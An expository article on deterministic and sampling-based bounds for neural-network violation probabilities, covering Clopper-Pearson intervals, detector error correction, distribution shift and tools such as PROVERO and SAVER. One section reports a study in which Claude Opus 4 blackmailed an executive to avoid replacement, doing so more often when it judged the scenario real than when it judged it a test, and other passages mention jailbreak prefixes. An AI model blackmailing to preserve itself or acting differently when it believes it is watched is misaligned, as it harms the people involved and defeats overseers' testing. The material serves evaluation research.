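# Deterministic and sampling-based bounds on the probability that a neural network has a property

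## The probability to be bounded and the two kinds of bound

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights. The network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The weights and operations stay fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same output.

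Some outputs count as failures, such as when a credit-scoring network turns down an applicant it should accept or a chatbot reveals a private email address. A *property* is a condition that an output either meets or violates, and the *detector* is the program, model or person that decides which. The *violation probability*, written p, is the chance of a violation, and it is defined only once someone has specified what is random. Two kinds of method bound p. One calculates bounds from the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words, and these bounds hold with certainty. The other draws outputs at random, counts the violations and uses statistics to calculate bounds that hold with high confidence.

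### How a language model produces a response

A language model is a network that takes in text and returns a list of probabilities. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The computation is deterministic, so the same text yields the same list.

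The randomness comes in with the next step, which Aboulalaâ pictures as a dart thrown at a line of length one. Each token owns a piece of the line as long as its probability, and the token whose piece the dart hits becomes the next word. The program appends it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, throws another dart, and goes on until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

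P(response) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing the most likely token at all of the first seven steps is about 0.0037. Any single long response is therefore nearly always improbable, and p for a language model is a sum over an enormous number of such responses.

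Operators rarely sample from the model's unmodified token probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token each time, which makes the response deterministic. A temperature below one raises the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, and a temperature above one makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A violation that has to begin with a rare token can thus have a small positive probability under plain sampling and zero probability under top-k. Because p depends on both the model and its decoding settings, a bound on p is incomplete unless it specifies those settings.

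### Where the randomness lies

In the oldest version of the problem the weights are fixed, the network is deterministic, and the input is random. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, take a network that makes hiring or credit decisions and a probability distribution over the people who apply. Here

p = P(net(x) violates the property), with x drawn from the input distribution.

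Language models also fit this form if decoding is greedy. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) draws token strings from a stated distribution and estimates how often the model's most likely next token is a chosen target.

Alternatively the prompt stays fixed and only the response varies. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, study, among other things, prompts that may lead a model to give out an email address from the Enron corpus. For one such prompt,

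p = the sum of P(r) over all responses r that violate the property.

The weights themselves can also be random. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has single values, and each draw from that distribution produces one ordinary network. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, fix a set T of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs and ask for the probability that a drawn network sends every point of T into S. The violation probability is the complement:

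p = P(f_w(x) lies outside S for at least one x in T), with the weights w drawn from their distribution.

One example is a network trained on noisy data around the curve y = x³, with T the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 and S the interval from −5 to 5. The probability p does not depend on any distribution over inputs. A drawn network counts as a violation whether it fails at a single point of T or at every point, so p is a much stricter quantity than the chance that a random network errs on a random input.

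The sources of randomness can also combine. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot treats demographic groups differently. It takes a pair of prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, puts the same random prefix in front of both, and passes the two responses to a bias detector. The prefix may be 100 random tokens or a scrambled version of a jailbreak, a text written to get a model past its safety training. In the main experiments the responses are also sampled, with temperature 1 and top-k of 10, so p is a probability over both the prefix and the response tokens.

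The same model can have very different values of p depending on which of these a claim is about. Suppose a model receives one of 100 equally likely prompts. On 99 of them it never violates the property, and on the last it does so in 40 percent of sampled responses. Then p is 0.4 if that last prompt is fixed, and 0.004 if the prompt is also drawn at random. Under greedy decoding, p is zero if the greedy response to the last prompt satisfies the property.

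### Three results that look alike

Suppose three analysts study a bank's chatbot on one fixed prompt, and the property is that the response contains no customer's account number. The first reports that p is at most 0.03, the second that p is at most 0.03 at 95% confidence, and the third that p is about 0.01.

The first statement is a *deterministic bound*. The analyst might have got it by going through possible responses, adding up the exact probabilities of those that meet the property, and stopping when the total reached 0.97. The remaining responses then have a total probability of 0.03, so p cannot be higher than that. If she has also found violating responses with a total probability of 0.004, p lies between 0.004 and 0.03. The difference, 0.026, is the *undecided mass*, the probability of the responses she has not yet settled. If she had stopped sooner, the bound would have been looser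 but still true. A method is *sound* if its stated bounds are never wrong under its assumptions. The assumptions matter because the bound applies only to this model, this prompt, these decoding settings and this detector.

The second statement is a *confidence bound*. The analyst drew 300 independent responses, and the detector flagged three. He then asked how large p could be before so few violations became unlikely. At p = 0.03, a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. That chance is exactly 5 percent at p = 0.026, which he rounded up. The procedure does not rule out an unrepresentative sample, so the bound can be false, as it would be if p were really 0.05.

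"About 0.01" is an *estimate*, here three divided by 300. It comes with no proof that p is above or below it. Suppose the bank requires p to be below 0.02. The estimate suggests that the chatbot complies, but a chatbot with p exactly 0.02 would produce three or fewer violations in roughly 15 percent of such samples. Neither bound establishes compliance either, but this is clear from the bounds themselves, since 0.03 is above the limit.

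Published papers do not distinguish these terms consistently. Chaudhary and colleagues use "certificate" for a confidence bound, whereas the "certified risk" of Suresh and colleagues is deterministic. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability, and prefer sound methods for high-risk uses. Readers can classify a result by checking whether the procedure uses random sampling and then looking for a stated error rate.

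### What 95% confidence means

The 95 percent describes the procedure. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, give the standard definition of a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has a 95 percent chance of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is. Many procedures, including the one above, produce intervals that miss the true value a little less often than the allowed 5 percent of the time.

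The bound does not imply a 95 percent chance that p is below 0.03 for the bank's chatbot. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, considered whether such a conclusion follows and wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative". Once the sample is in, the bound is either true or false, and the theory assigns no probability to either. Morey and colleagues show why with a deliberately bad procedure for finding an unknown average. It takes two independent measurements and reports the interval of all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, but nobody who has seen the resulting interval would give it a 50 percent chance of being right. The usual intervals for a violation probability behave far better, but the definition of a confidence procedure alone does not guarantee this.

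*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that Bayesian credible intervals do give a probability for p itself, but they require a prior distribution, an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. The same paper adds that the 95 percent holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. For sampled outputs, this means independent draws from the distribution named in the claim. A flawed sampler can produce wrong bounds far more often than one time in 20.

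A confidence level limits how often the bounds are wrong over many uses. Chaudhary and colleagues checked this by simulation for the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard method for counts of successes and failures. They chose 11 evenly spaced true probabilities from 0 to 1, simulated 50 yes-or-no outcomes for each, computed the interval, and repeated this 1,000 times. For each of the 11 values, more than 95 percent of the intervals contained the true probability. The simulation tested the statistics under perfect sampling. It did not test their bias detector, which agreed with human judges in 76 percent of cases on one of the two datasets. For that dataset they computed 250 intervals for each model and type of prefix. At the nominal error rate of 5 percent, as many as a dozen intervals in each batch could be expected to miss the true probability, and there is no way to tell which ones.

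### Levels of access

Which of these results an analyst can produce depends on how much of the model she can access. With *text-only access*, she can only send inputs and read outputs, so she can sample to get estimates and confidence bounds. *Token-probability access* also gives her the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens. She can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a response to get its exact probability, which she could only estimate from sampled texts. *White-box access* lets her read the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes. She can then trace what the network does to a whole range of inputs at once.

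Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use similar levels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access matches text-only access, although evaluators sometimes also see a model's written reasoning. Grey-box access includes token probabilities and some other partial views of the internals, such as hidden activations. The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is not settled, since Suresh and colleagues describe their need for full token probabilities as a need for "white-box access". Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

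### The case for sampling

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude from this that they should bound their probability by sampling. They consider exact computation infeasible because about 10 to the power 10,000 prompts fit into a context of some 2,000 tokens. For deterministic lower and upper bounds, they cite *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), which bounds probabilities for networks with random weights or uncertain inputs. But such bounds take a lot of computation and require white-box access, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4. With 50 samples per interval and a minute or two of running time, they obtained 95% confidence bounds for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude through the text interface available to any customer. For GPT-4 under scrambled jailbreaks, the average interval for the probability of a biased pair of responses was 0.04 to 0.20 on the larger dataset.

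The argument names two obstacles to a deterministic bound, the computation it requires and access to the network's weights, and either could exist without the other. If the bound requires too much computation, a developer with all the weights is no better able to compute it than an outsider. If access is the only obstacle, the developer could compute the bound and publish it, and an outsider would need only permission to use the weights.

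Each part therefore needs its own test. Comparisons of computing time must also account for precision, because a guarantee that p lies between 0 and 1 is uninformative however quickly it is computed. Chaudhary and colleagues note that existing verifiers become so imprecise on larger models that their results are inconclusive. The experiments of Berrada and colleagues give limited guidance here, since they concern image classifiers and not language models. The test for access is whether a deterministic bound needs the model's weights. Suresh and colleagues compute such bounds from token probabilities alone, for one prompt at a time.

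## Choosing the distribution, the property and the detector

A bound holds only for a written specification of the property, the detector and the distribution of the random inputs or responses. For example, a deterministic bound for one prompt does not apply to any other prompt. A correctly calculated bound can still be useless if its specification has little to do with how people use the model.

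### What each distribution measures

The simplest distribution is uniform over a box around one input. Boetius and colleagues use such boxes for a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Around each of 25 reference inputs, they let two of the five input numbers vary by up to 5 percent of their range, and they bound the probability of each possible output. If one of those outputs is wrong for the situation, p is the fraction of the box on which the network produces it. This is not the chance of an error per flight, because real encounters are not spread evenly over a box. They also picked the reference inputs at random, because the training data are not public, so the boxes were not chosen to match situations that are common in the air.

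A probability computed under a model of the population is closer to what a user wants to know. For example, *demographic parity*, a fairness condition for hiring or credit decisions, requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least, say, 0.8 times that of the advantaged group. Both rates depend on who applies. Boetius and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian network, which describes how variables such as age, education and working hours depend on one another, to US census data. The probability of approval is then the share of people who would be approved if applicants resembled the fitted model. The applicants to one bank may not resemble it, and the bound doesn't account for errors in the fit. Approval rates of 41 and 50 percent pass the test with a ratio of 0.82, but if the first rate is really 39 percent, the ratio is 0.78 and the network fails.

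For language models, one option is to keep the user's question fixed and put a random prefix in front of it. In their bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues use either 100 random tokens or a scrambled jailbreak. They scramble a jailbreak by inserting each instruction from a second one with probability 0.2, then replacing each token with a random one with probability 0.01. For the open model Mistral 7B, the average interval for the probability of a biased pair of responses was 0 to 0.08 with random tokens but 0.58 to 0.78 with scrambled jailbreaks. Hardly any user types random tokens. The result for scrambled jailbreaks is more relevant to an operator who expects users to copy jailbreaks from the internet, although few of them will scramble the text this way.

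*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for more structured prompt distributions. The analyst supplies a graph whose nodes might be drugs and diseases, or objects on a road, and whose edges are the relations between them. A program picks related nodes at random and puts them into a template, such as a question about which drug treats one disease and is dangerous in another. Here p is the chance of a wrong answer to a random question of this form, drawn with weights the analyst chose, and it can depend heavily on those weights. In one of the driving programs, the model is given a road scene with or without a barrier and must say whether the car needs to stop. A model that always answers no has p = 0.5 if half the scenes contain a barrier, and p = 0.001 if one in a thousand does.

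Finally, the prompt can stay fixed while only the response varies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for responses of up to 128 tokens. Here p is the long-run share of harmful responses when a user sends exactly the same prompt repeatedly, so rewording the prompt can change p.

Decoding settings are also part of the distribution. In one *Lumos* experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues put the probability that Qwen3 4B leaks an email address at 0.24 to 0.48 over all the responses it can generate, but at 0.01 to 0.06 when they sampled responses with the default decoding. They attribute the gap to the decoding.

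### One prompt or a population of prompts

Suppose one analyst shows that a bank's chatbot reveals account numbers with probability at most 0.001 on the prompt "What is my balance?". Another shows that the probability is at most 0.01 over all the prompts customers send. The first number is smaller, but neither result implies the other. Write P(x) for the share of prompts that are x, and p(x) for the violation probability on x alone. The population value is a weighted average:

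p = Σ P(x) × p(x), summed over all prompts x.

The first analyst has bounded one term of this sum, and the second has bounded the total. Under the second bound, some prompts can still cause a violation every time, provided they make up no more than 1 percent of the traffic.

A bound on one of these probabilities can imply a bound on the other. Since p is the sum of P(x)p(x) over all prompts, p(x) is at most p divided by P(x). If the balance question makes up 5 percent of the traffic, the population bound of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.2 for that question, which is much weaker than the first analyst's result. For a question that one customer in a million asks, it gives no limit. In the other direction, multiplying a lower bound on p(x) by P(x) gives a lower bound on p, but an upper bound on p requires information about the other prompts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues bound p by drawing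 50 prompts at random, computing deterministic bounds for each, averaging them and adding a margin for sampling error. The result is a confidence bound because the prompts are a random sample.

### When deployment differs from the test

Analysts usually have to test a model on one distribution of inputs and release it into another. The tested bound still implies something about deployment if no input is much more common there than it was in the test. Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test, D(x) its probability in deployment, and v(x) the chance that the model's output for x violates the property. Suppose that D(x) is at most r × T(x) for every x. Then

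p in deployment = Σ D(x) × v(x) ≤ r × Σ T(x) × v(x) = r × p in the test.

Suppose 0.5 percent of the test prompts were in Welsh, and the bank then opens its chatbot in a region where half the prompts are. If the mixture of Welsh prompts is the same in both places, and so is the mixture of other prompts, r is 100. A tested bound of 0.0003 then becomes a deployment bound of 0.03, or 3 percent. The failure rate could reach this bound if every violation in the test came from a Welsh prompt. The chatbot could then have failed on 6 percent of Welsh prompts, which would be 3 percent of all prompts in the new region.

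Deployment often includes some inputs that the test left out, so no value of r covers every input. The analyst can set these inputs aside and count them all as violations. If they make up a share s of deployment traffic, the bound becomes r × p + s. If 1 percent of the chatbot's inputs are new, its bound rises from 3 to 4 percent. In practice, r and s are hard to know before release because a developer often has only a rough idea of what users will send.

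This argument fails against an attacker, who chooses inputs after studying the model. If the attacker always sends the same input x, then D(x) = 1 and r has to be at least 1 / T(x). A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^400 different prefixes of 100 tokens, so under uniform sampling r would have to be 10^400. No r works if the test could never have produced x, or if T is a continuous distribution such as the uniform box, because the probability of x under T is then zero. The tested p limits an average of v(x), but the attacker wants the input with the largest v(x), which can be 1 when the average is 0.0003.

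The random prefixes of Chaudhary and colleagues illustrate the difference. They include every jailbreak that is exactly 100 tokens long, known or undiscovered, but each has so little probability that it barely affects p. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their specifications as covering average-case behaviour. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many prompts. If p is 0.0003, 10,000 independent draws from the test distribution give a 95 percent chance of at least one violation.

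### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also behave differently when they are tested, even without an attacker. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They asked the model to first consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison does not establish the cause, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert rule-breaking and that unawareness increases it.

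The signs that a prompt is a test are part of the input, which is a problem for a bound. For example, a test prompt may use an invented company name or an implausibly convenient set of emails. If test prompts always have these signs and real prompts never do, then T(x) is zero for every real prompt and no r exists. A bound from such a test can be correct for test prompts but far too low for deployment. Deterministic bounds have the same weakness, because they also start from prompts that someone wrote or sampled. Drawing the test prompts from real traffic reduces the problem, but an agent that uses software tools may still be able to tell a simulated tool from a real one.

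### What counts as a violation

A property may cover less than its name suggests. In another *Lumos* driving test, the model must say whether a right turn is possible. The road is always clear for one, and any answer except yes is a violation. In heavy rain, the violation probability for Qwen2-VL, an image-reading model, was between 0.90 and 0.97. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, but in the violation they print, the model advises against the turn because visibility is poor, which they describe as more cautious than necessary. A model that answered yes to every question would satisfy this property perfectly but would be unsafe as a driver.

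Refusals cause a similar problem. In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues found that several models, including Claude and Llama, often avoided bias by declining to answer. A chatbot that refuses every request has p = 0 for almost any property about harmful content. An upper bound on p is therefore more informative when reported with how often the model gives a useful answer.

The form of the property also affects which methods can bound its probability. Nazeri and colleagues define a property as *prefix-closed* if every continuation of a violating response, up to the length limit, also violates the property. "The response contains no customer's account number" is prefix-closed because later text cannot remove the number. For such a property, an algorithm that finds a violating beginning can count all its continuations as violations without generating them.

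Other properties can only be judged once the response is complete. A half-written response may lack a required closing warning, but the next sentence could supply it. Whether a computer program runs or an argument reaches the right conclusion also can't be judged until it is finished. In the study by Chaudhary and colleagues, bias can also lie in the difference between two complete responses, even if neither would count as biased alone.

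If a property is prefix-closed, any response that violates it within 128 tokens still violates it when the limit is 1,000, so p can only grow as the limit rises. A lower bound computed for 128 tokens therefore remains valid at higher limits, but an upper bound may not.

Whether a property is prefix-closed also depends on the detector, which Nazeri and colleagues allow to be a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A list of forbidden words always gives a prefix-closed property. A classifier, however, might flag "The account number is 4417" and then accept the complete sentence "The account number is 4417 in this invented example". An algorithm that counts every continuation of the flagged beginning would then report a lower bound that may be too high. One fix is to redefine a violation as a response with at least one flagged beginning. This makes the property prefix-closed,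 but the classifier must then examine up to 128 beginnings of each response and could raise a false alarm on any of them.

### Errors in the detector

Let q be the probability that the detector flags a response. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both groups, so

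q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of responses, with an FPR of 0.8 percent and a TPR of 90 percent. Then p is (0.01 − 0.008) / (0.9 − 0.008), or about 0.22 percent. The flagged rate is more than four times p, and about 80 percent of the flags are false alarms.

The correction depends on accurate values for both error rates, and for rare violations the FPR has to be known very precisely. If the analyst estimated the FPR of 0.8 percent from eight false alarms among 1,000 acceptable responses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.6 percent. An FPR of 0.35 percent would make p about 0.7 percent, while an FPR of 1 percent would make p zero because false alarms would account for all the flags. An analyst who needs only an upper bound doesn't need the FPR. Since q is at least p × TPR, p is at most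 q / TPR, which is 1.1 percent here.

Missed violations matter more when violations are common. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bias detector with the majority verdict of three people on 490 pairs of responses. The annotators judged 93 percent of the flagged pairs to be biased, but the detector caught only 50 percent of the pairs they judged biased. Together with the overall agreement of 76 percent, these figures imply a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of about 0.03. Corrected for these error rates, the interval of 0.04 to 0.20 for GPT-4 under scrambled jailbreaks becomes roughly 0.02 to 0.36. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the true bias is worse than their bounds indicate. At these error rates, that is true when p is above about 6 percent, but at lower values false alarms outnumber missed cases and the detector overstates the bias. The correction also assumes that the error rates,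 which they measured on responses from seven models together, hold for GPT-4. The human verdicts are also disputable, since Chaudhary and colleagues consider some of the supposed false alarms to be genuine bias.

Their detector for the smaller dataset shows how a rule can change p even when the model stays the same. It looks for phrases such as "I agree" and reports bias if the model agrees with a stereotype about some groups and not others. A model that agreed or disagreed by coin toss would count as biased half the time with two groups and three quarters of the time with three.

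Deterministic bounds are subject to all these errors, because they are bounds on q. Nazeri and colleagues test a prompt that asks for Python packages to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Their detector looks for three names, including the networking tool Scapy. It flags a response that warns against hacking and then mentions Scapy, but misses one that recommends only tools not on the list. The resulting lower bound is certain for the probability that a response contains a listed name, but much less certain for the probability that it helps with hacking.

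If the property is that certain strings do not appear, such as a bank's actual account numbers, an exact search makes no errors and deterministic bounds remain certain. For properties that require judgement, the analyst can apply the correction to deterministic bounds too. If the earlier bounds of 0.004 and 0.03 for the bank's chatbot came from a classifier with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 0.8 percent, the correction lowers the upper bound to about 0.025 and the lower bound to zero. The corrected bounds no longer hold with certainty, because the error rates are estimated from samples.

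## Confidence bounds from sampled outputs

Anyone with text-only access to a model can bound p by sampling, once there is a written specification and a detector. The method has four steps:

1. Fix the number of samples n and the confidence level.
2. Draw n independent cases from the distribution in the specification.
3. Run the detector on each output and count the violations, x.
4. Calculate the bounds from n, x and the confidence level.

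A case is whatever the specification leaves random, such as a response to a fixed prompt, or a random prompt together with its response. If the cases are independent, each one is a violation with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. The count x then follows the binomial distribution:

P(x = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n.

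### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published a simple limit in 1963 on how far the observed share x/n is likely to be from p:

P(|x/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Here ε is the error the analyst is willing to accept. If she wants a larger error to occur at most a fraction α of the time, she sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for n:

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(40) is about 3.689. Dividing by 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 gives 18,445 samples. Because the error is squared in this formula, an error of 0.001 takes 100 times as many samples, or about 1.84 million.

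Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, so its margin must be wide enough for p = 0.5, where the count varies most. This makes the bound loose when violations are rare. The bank's chatbot from the first section produced three violations in 300 responses. If only an upper bound is needed, the inequality adds a margin of 0.071 to the observed rate of 0.01, so p is at most 0.081. The bound in the first section was 0.026, from the same data and at the same confidence.

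Hoeffding's inequality has the advantage that it applies to any independent values between 0 and 1, including scores and averages, whereas the binomial distribution applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The bound of 0.026 came from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. It keeps every value of p that the observed count does not make implausible. The upper bound p_U is the value at which a count of x or lower would have probability α/2, and the lower bound p_L is the value at which a count of x or higher would have probability α/2:

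Σ C(n, k) × p_U^k × (1 − p_U)^(n − k) = α/2, summed over k from 0 to x

Σ C(n, k) × p_L^k × (1 − p_L)^(n − k) = α/2, summed over k from x to n.

The lower bound is 0 if x is 0, and the upper bound is 1 if x is n. Statistical software solves both equations immediately. For three violations in 300 responses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.029.

An analyst who needs only the upper bound can replace α/2 with α in the first equation and ignore the second. This gives the one-sided bound of 0.026. A report should state whether its upper bound is one-sided or comes from a two-sided interval, because the same data give different upper bounds at the same nominal confidence.

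Many textbooks teach a quicker interval, the Wald interval, which treats x/n as normally distributed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds the failure rates of control programs trained by trial and error, rejects this interval because it misses the true value far too often when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, when x = 0, the Wald interval contains only zero. A model with p = 0.01 produces no violations in 37 percent of samples of 100, and the interval misses p in all of those samples.

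The Clopper-Pearson interval is usually wider than it has to be. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the coverage guarantee holds for every n and every p, and attributes the extra width to the count being a whole number. Suppose n is 50 and the analyst computes one-sided 95% upper bounds. The bound is 0.058 if she sees no violations and 0.091 if she sees one, and no value in between is possible. If p is 0.05, the bound is never wrong, because even its smallest possible value is above p. If p is 0.06 or 0.09, the bound is wrong only when she sees no violations, which happens 4.5% of the time at 0.06 and 0.9% of the time at 0.09. The error rate reaches the permitted 5% only at isolated values of p.

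### When no violation appears

If x is zero, the equation for the one-sided upper bound has a simple solution. The chance of no violations in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this bound is close to 3/n for large n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

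| Samples (n) | 95% upper bound, no violations | 3/n | 95% upper bound, one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 | 0.0466 |
| 3,000 | 0.000998 | 0.001 | 0.00158 |
| 3 million | 0.000000999 | 0.000001 | 0.00000158 |

To show that p is at most 0.001, an analyst who sees no violations needs 2,995 samples with the exact formula and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's inequality. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version of the exact formula, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

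Sampling is much less effective at proving that a rare violation is possible. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures and computed 99% intervals as the samples accumulated. They saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the bounds jumped each time one appeared. Even after a violation, the interval remains wide. With one violation in 3,000 samples, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.0000084 to 0.0019, so the upper bound is about 220 times the lower bound.

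When violations are rare, a tight upper bound also takes many samples. Claiming that p is below one in a million takes 3 million samples with no violations, and commercial interfaces charge for every response. Importance sampling, which makes violations more frequent and then corrects for this, can reduce the number needed.

### Network size and input dimension

None of these formulas contains the number of weights, layers or possible inputs. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. There are at least 10^400 possible prefixes of 100 tokens, but 3,000 sampled prefixes without a violation still show that p is below 0.001. The total computing time does grow with the size of the network, because a larger network takes longer to produce each output.

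Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, tested this approach on 38 image classifiers with about 3,000 to 50 million hidden units (the intermediate values a network computes). For each test image, they asked what share of slightly altered copies the network would misclassify. Testing VGG16 (15 million hidden units) took about 658,000 samples per image on average, and testing Inception-v3 (32 million) took about 664,000.

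ERAN, a deterministic verifier, ran out of time on all five of the largest networks. On the smaller networks it gave no answer for more than half the inputs once the permitted alteration exceeded 0.05. ERAN's task is harder, though, because it has to prove that no altered copy is misclassified, while the sampling method only has to show that misclassified copies are rare.

### Testing against a threshold

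Often the analyst only has to decide whether p is below some limit. The bank, for example, requires p to be below 0.02. If the analyst draws 149 responses and finds no violations, the 95% upper bound is just under 0.02 and the chatbot passes. But a chatbot with p = 0.01 would pass this test only 22% of the time, even though it meets the requirement. With a longer test that draws about 1,570 responses and allows up to 22 violations, a chatbot with p = 0.01 passes about 95% of the time and one with p = 0.02 about 5% of the time.

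The number of samples depends mainly on the gap between the p that should pass and the p that should fail. Baluta and colleagues built their tool, PROVERO, around this fact. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ, and PROVERO answers yes or no with two guarantees:

- if p ≤ θ, it answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, it answers no with probability at least 1 − δ.

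Either answer is acceptable if p lies between θ and θ + η.

PROVERO starts by comparing widely spaced values, which takes few samples because the number required grows with one over the square of the gap. In one example, the threshold θ is 0.1, η is 0.001, and the true p is 0.3. The program first compares two values below the threshold, 0.03 and 0.06. The sample shows that p is above 0.03, but p could still be on either side of 0.1. The program then compares two values above the threshold, 0.15 and 0.25. The sample shows that p is above 0.15, and therefore above the threshold, so the answer is no. If neither comparison gives an answer, the program halves the gaps and tries again. If p is very close to the threshold, it ends up comparing 0.1 with 0.101, which takes many samples.

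For this example with an error rate of 1 percent, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, whereas estimating p directly to the required precision takes over 55 million. At about 71 milliseconds per sample, the direct method would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO needs far fewer samples mainly because p is so far from the threshold. The direct method also needs fewer samples than they report, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with about 10.6 million.

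PROVERO relies on Chernoff bounds, which are general limits like Hoeffding's, so exact binomial calculations would also reduce the number of samples it needs. If 30 of the first 100 samples are violations, the one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.2, twice the threshold of 0.1. For the large classifiers, PROVERO used about 660,000 samples per image with the threshold and tolerance both set to 0.001. A single binomial test that answers yes if there are at most 45 violations can meet both guarantees with about 32,000 samples. An analyst can still test against a threshold, but with exact binomial calculations in place of the Chernoff bounds.

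### Sample bounds in the SAVER toolbox

When a network fails a requirement, its developer may want to know how far the requirement would have to be relaxed. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox for finding this out. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs, such as a disc. For each sampled output, the toolbox computes the signed distance to the edge of the set, which is negative inside and positive outside, so a positive distance indicates a violation. The distances also show how much larger or smaller the set would have to be to contain a given share of the outputs.

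SAVER offers two ways to choose the number of samples. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the observed share of outputs within every possible distance at once. For an error of ε and a confidence of 1 − β, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

This is the same number as in Hoeffding's formula, although Hoeffding's inequality covers only one distance. The guarantee therefore still holds if the user looks at the results before choosing a new boundary.

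The other way comes from scenario optimisation, a method for finding a solution that satisfies all the sampled cases. In SAVER, the solution is the smallest set of the chosen shape that contains every sampled output. If the set may miss at most a share Δ of future outputs, the requirement is

n ≥ (1/Δ) × (e / (e − 1)) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compare the two formulas on a small network with four inputs and two outputs. The acceptable set is a disc of radius 20,000, and the goal is to show with 99.9% confidence that it contains 99.9% of outputs. With ε = 0.001, the first formula requires 3,800,452 samples and the second requires 12,510. Both analyses find that the disc is large enough. The researchers can then shrink it to a radius of about 770 with the larger sample, but only to about 16,200 with the smaller one, because there the disc has to contain every sampled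 output, so the most extreme output determines its radius.

The two radii have different guarantees. The smaller disc contains 99.9 percent of the sampled outputs, but this share can be off by 0.001, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8 percent of future outputs. The scenario formula also requires more samples than necessary here. If all the sampled outputs fall inside the original disc, there are no violations, and the exact formula for that case requires 6,905 samples for the same claim.

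### Certificates for language models

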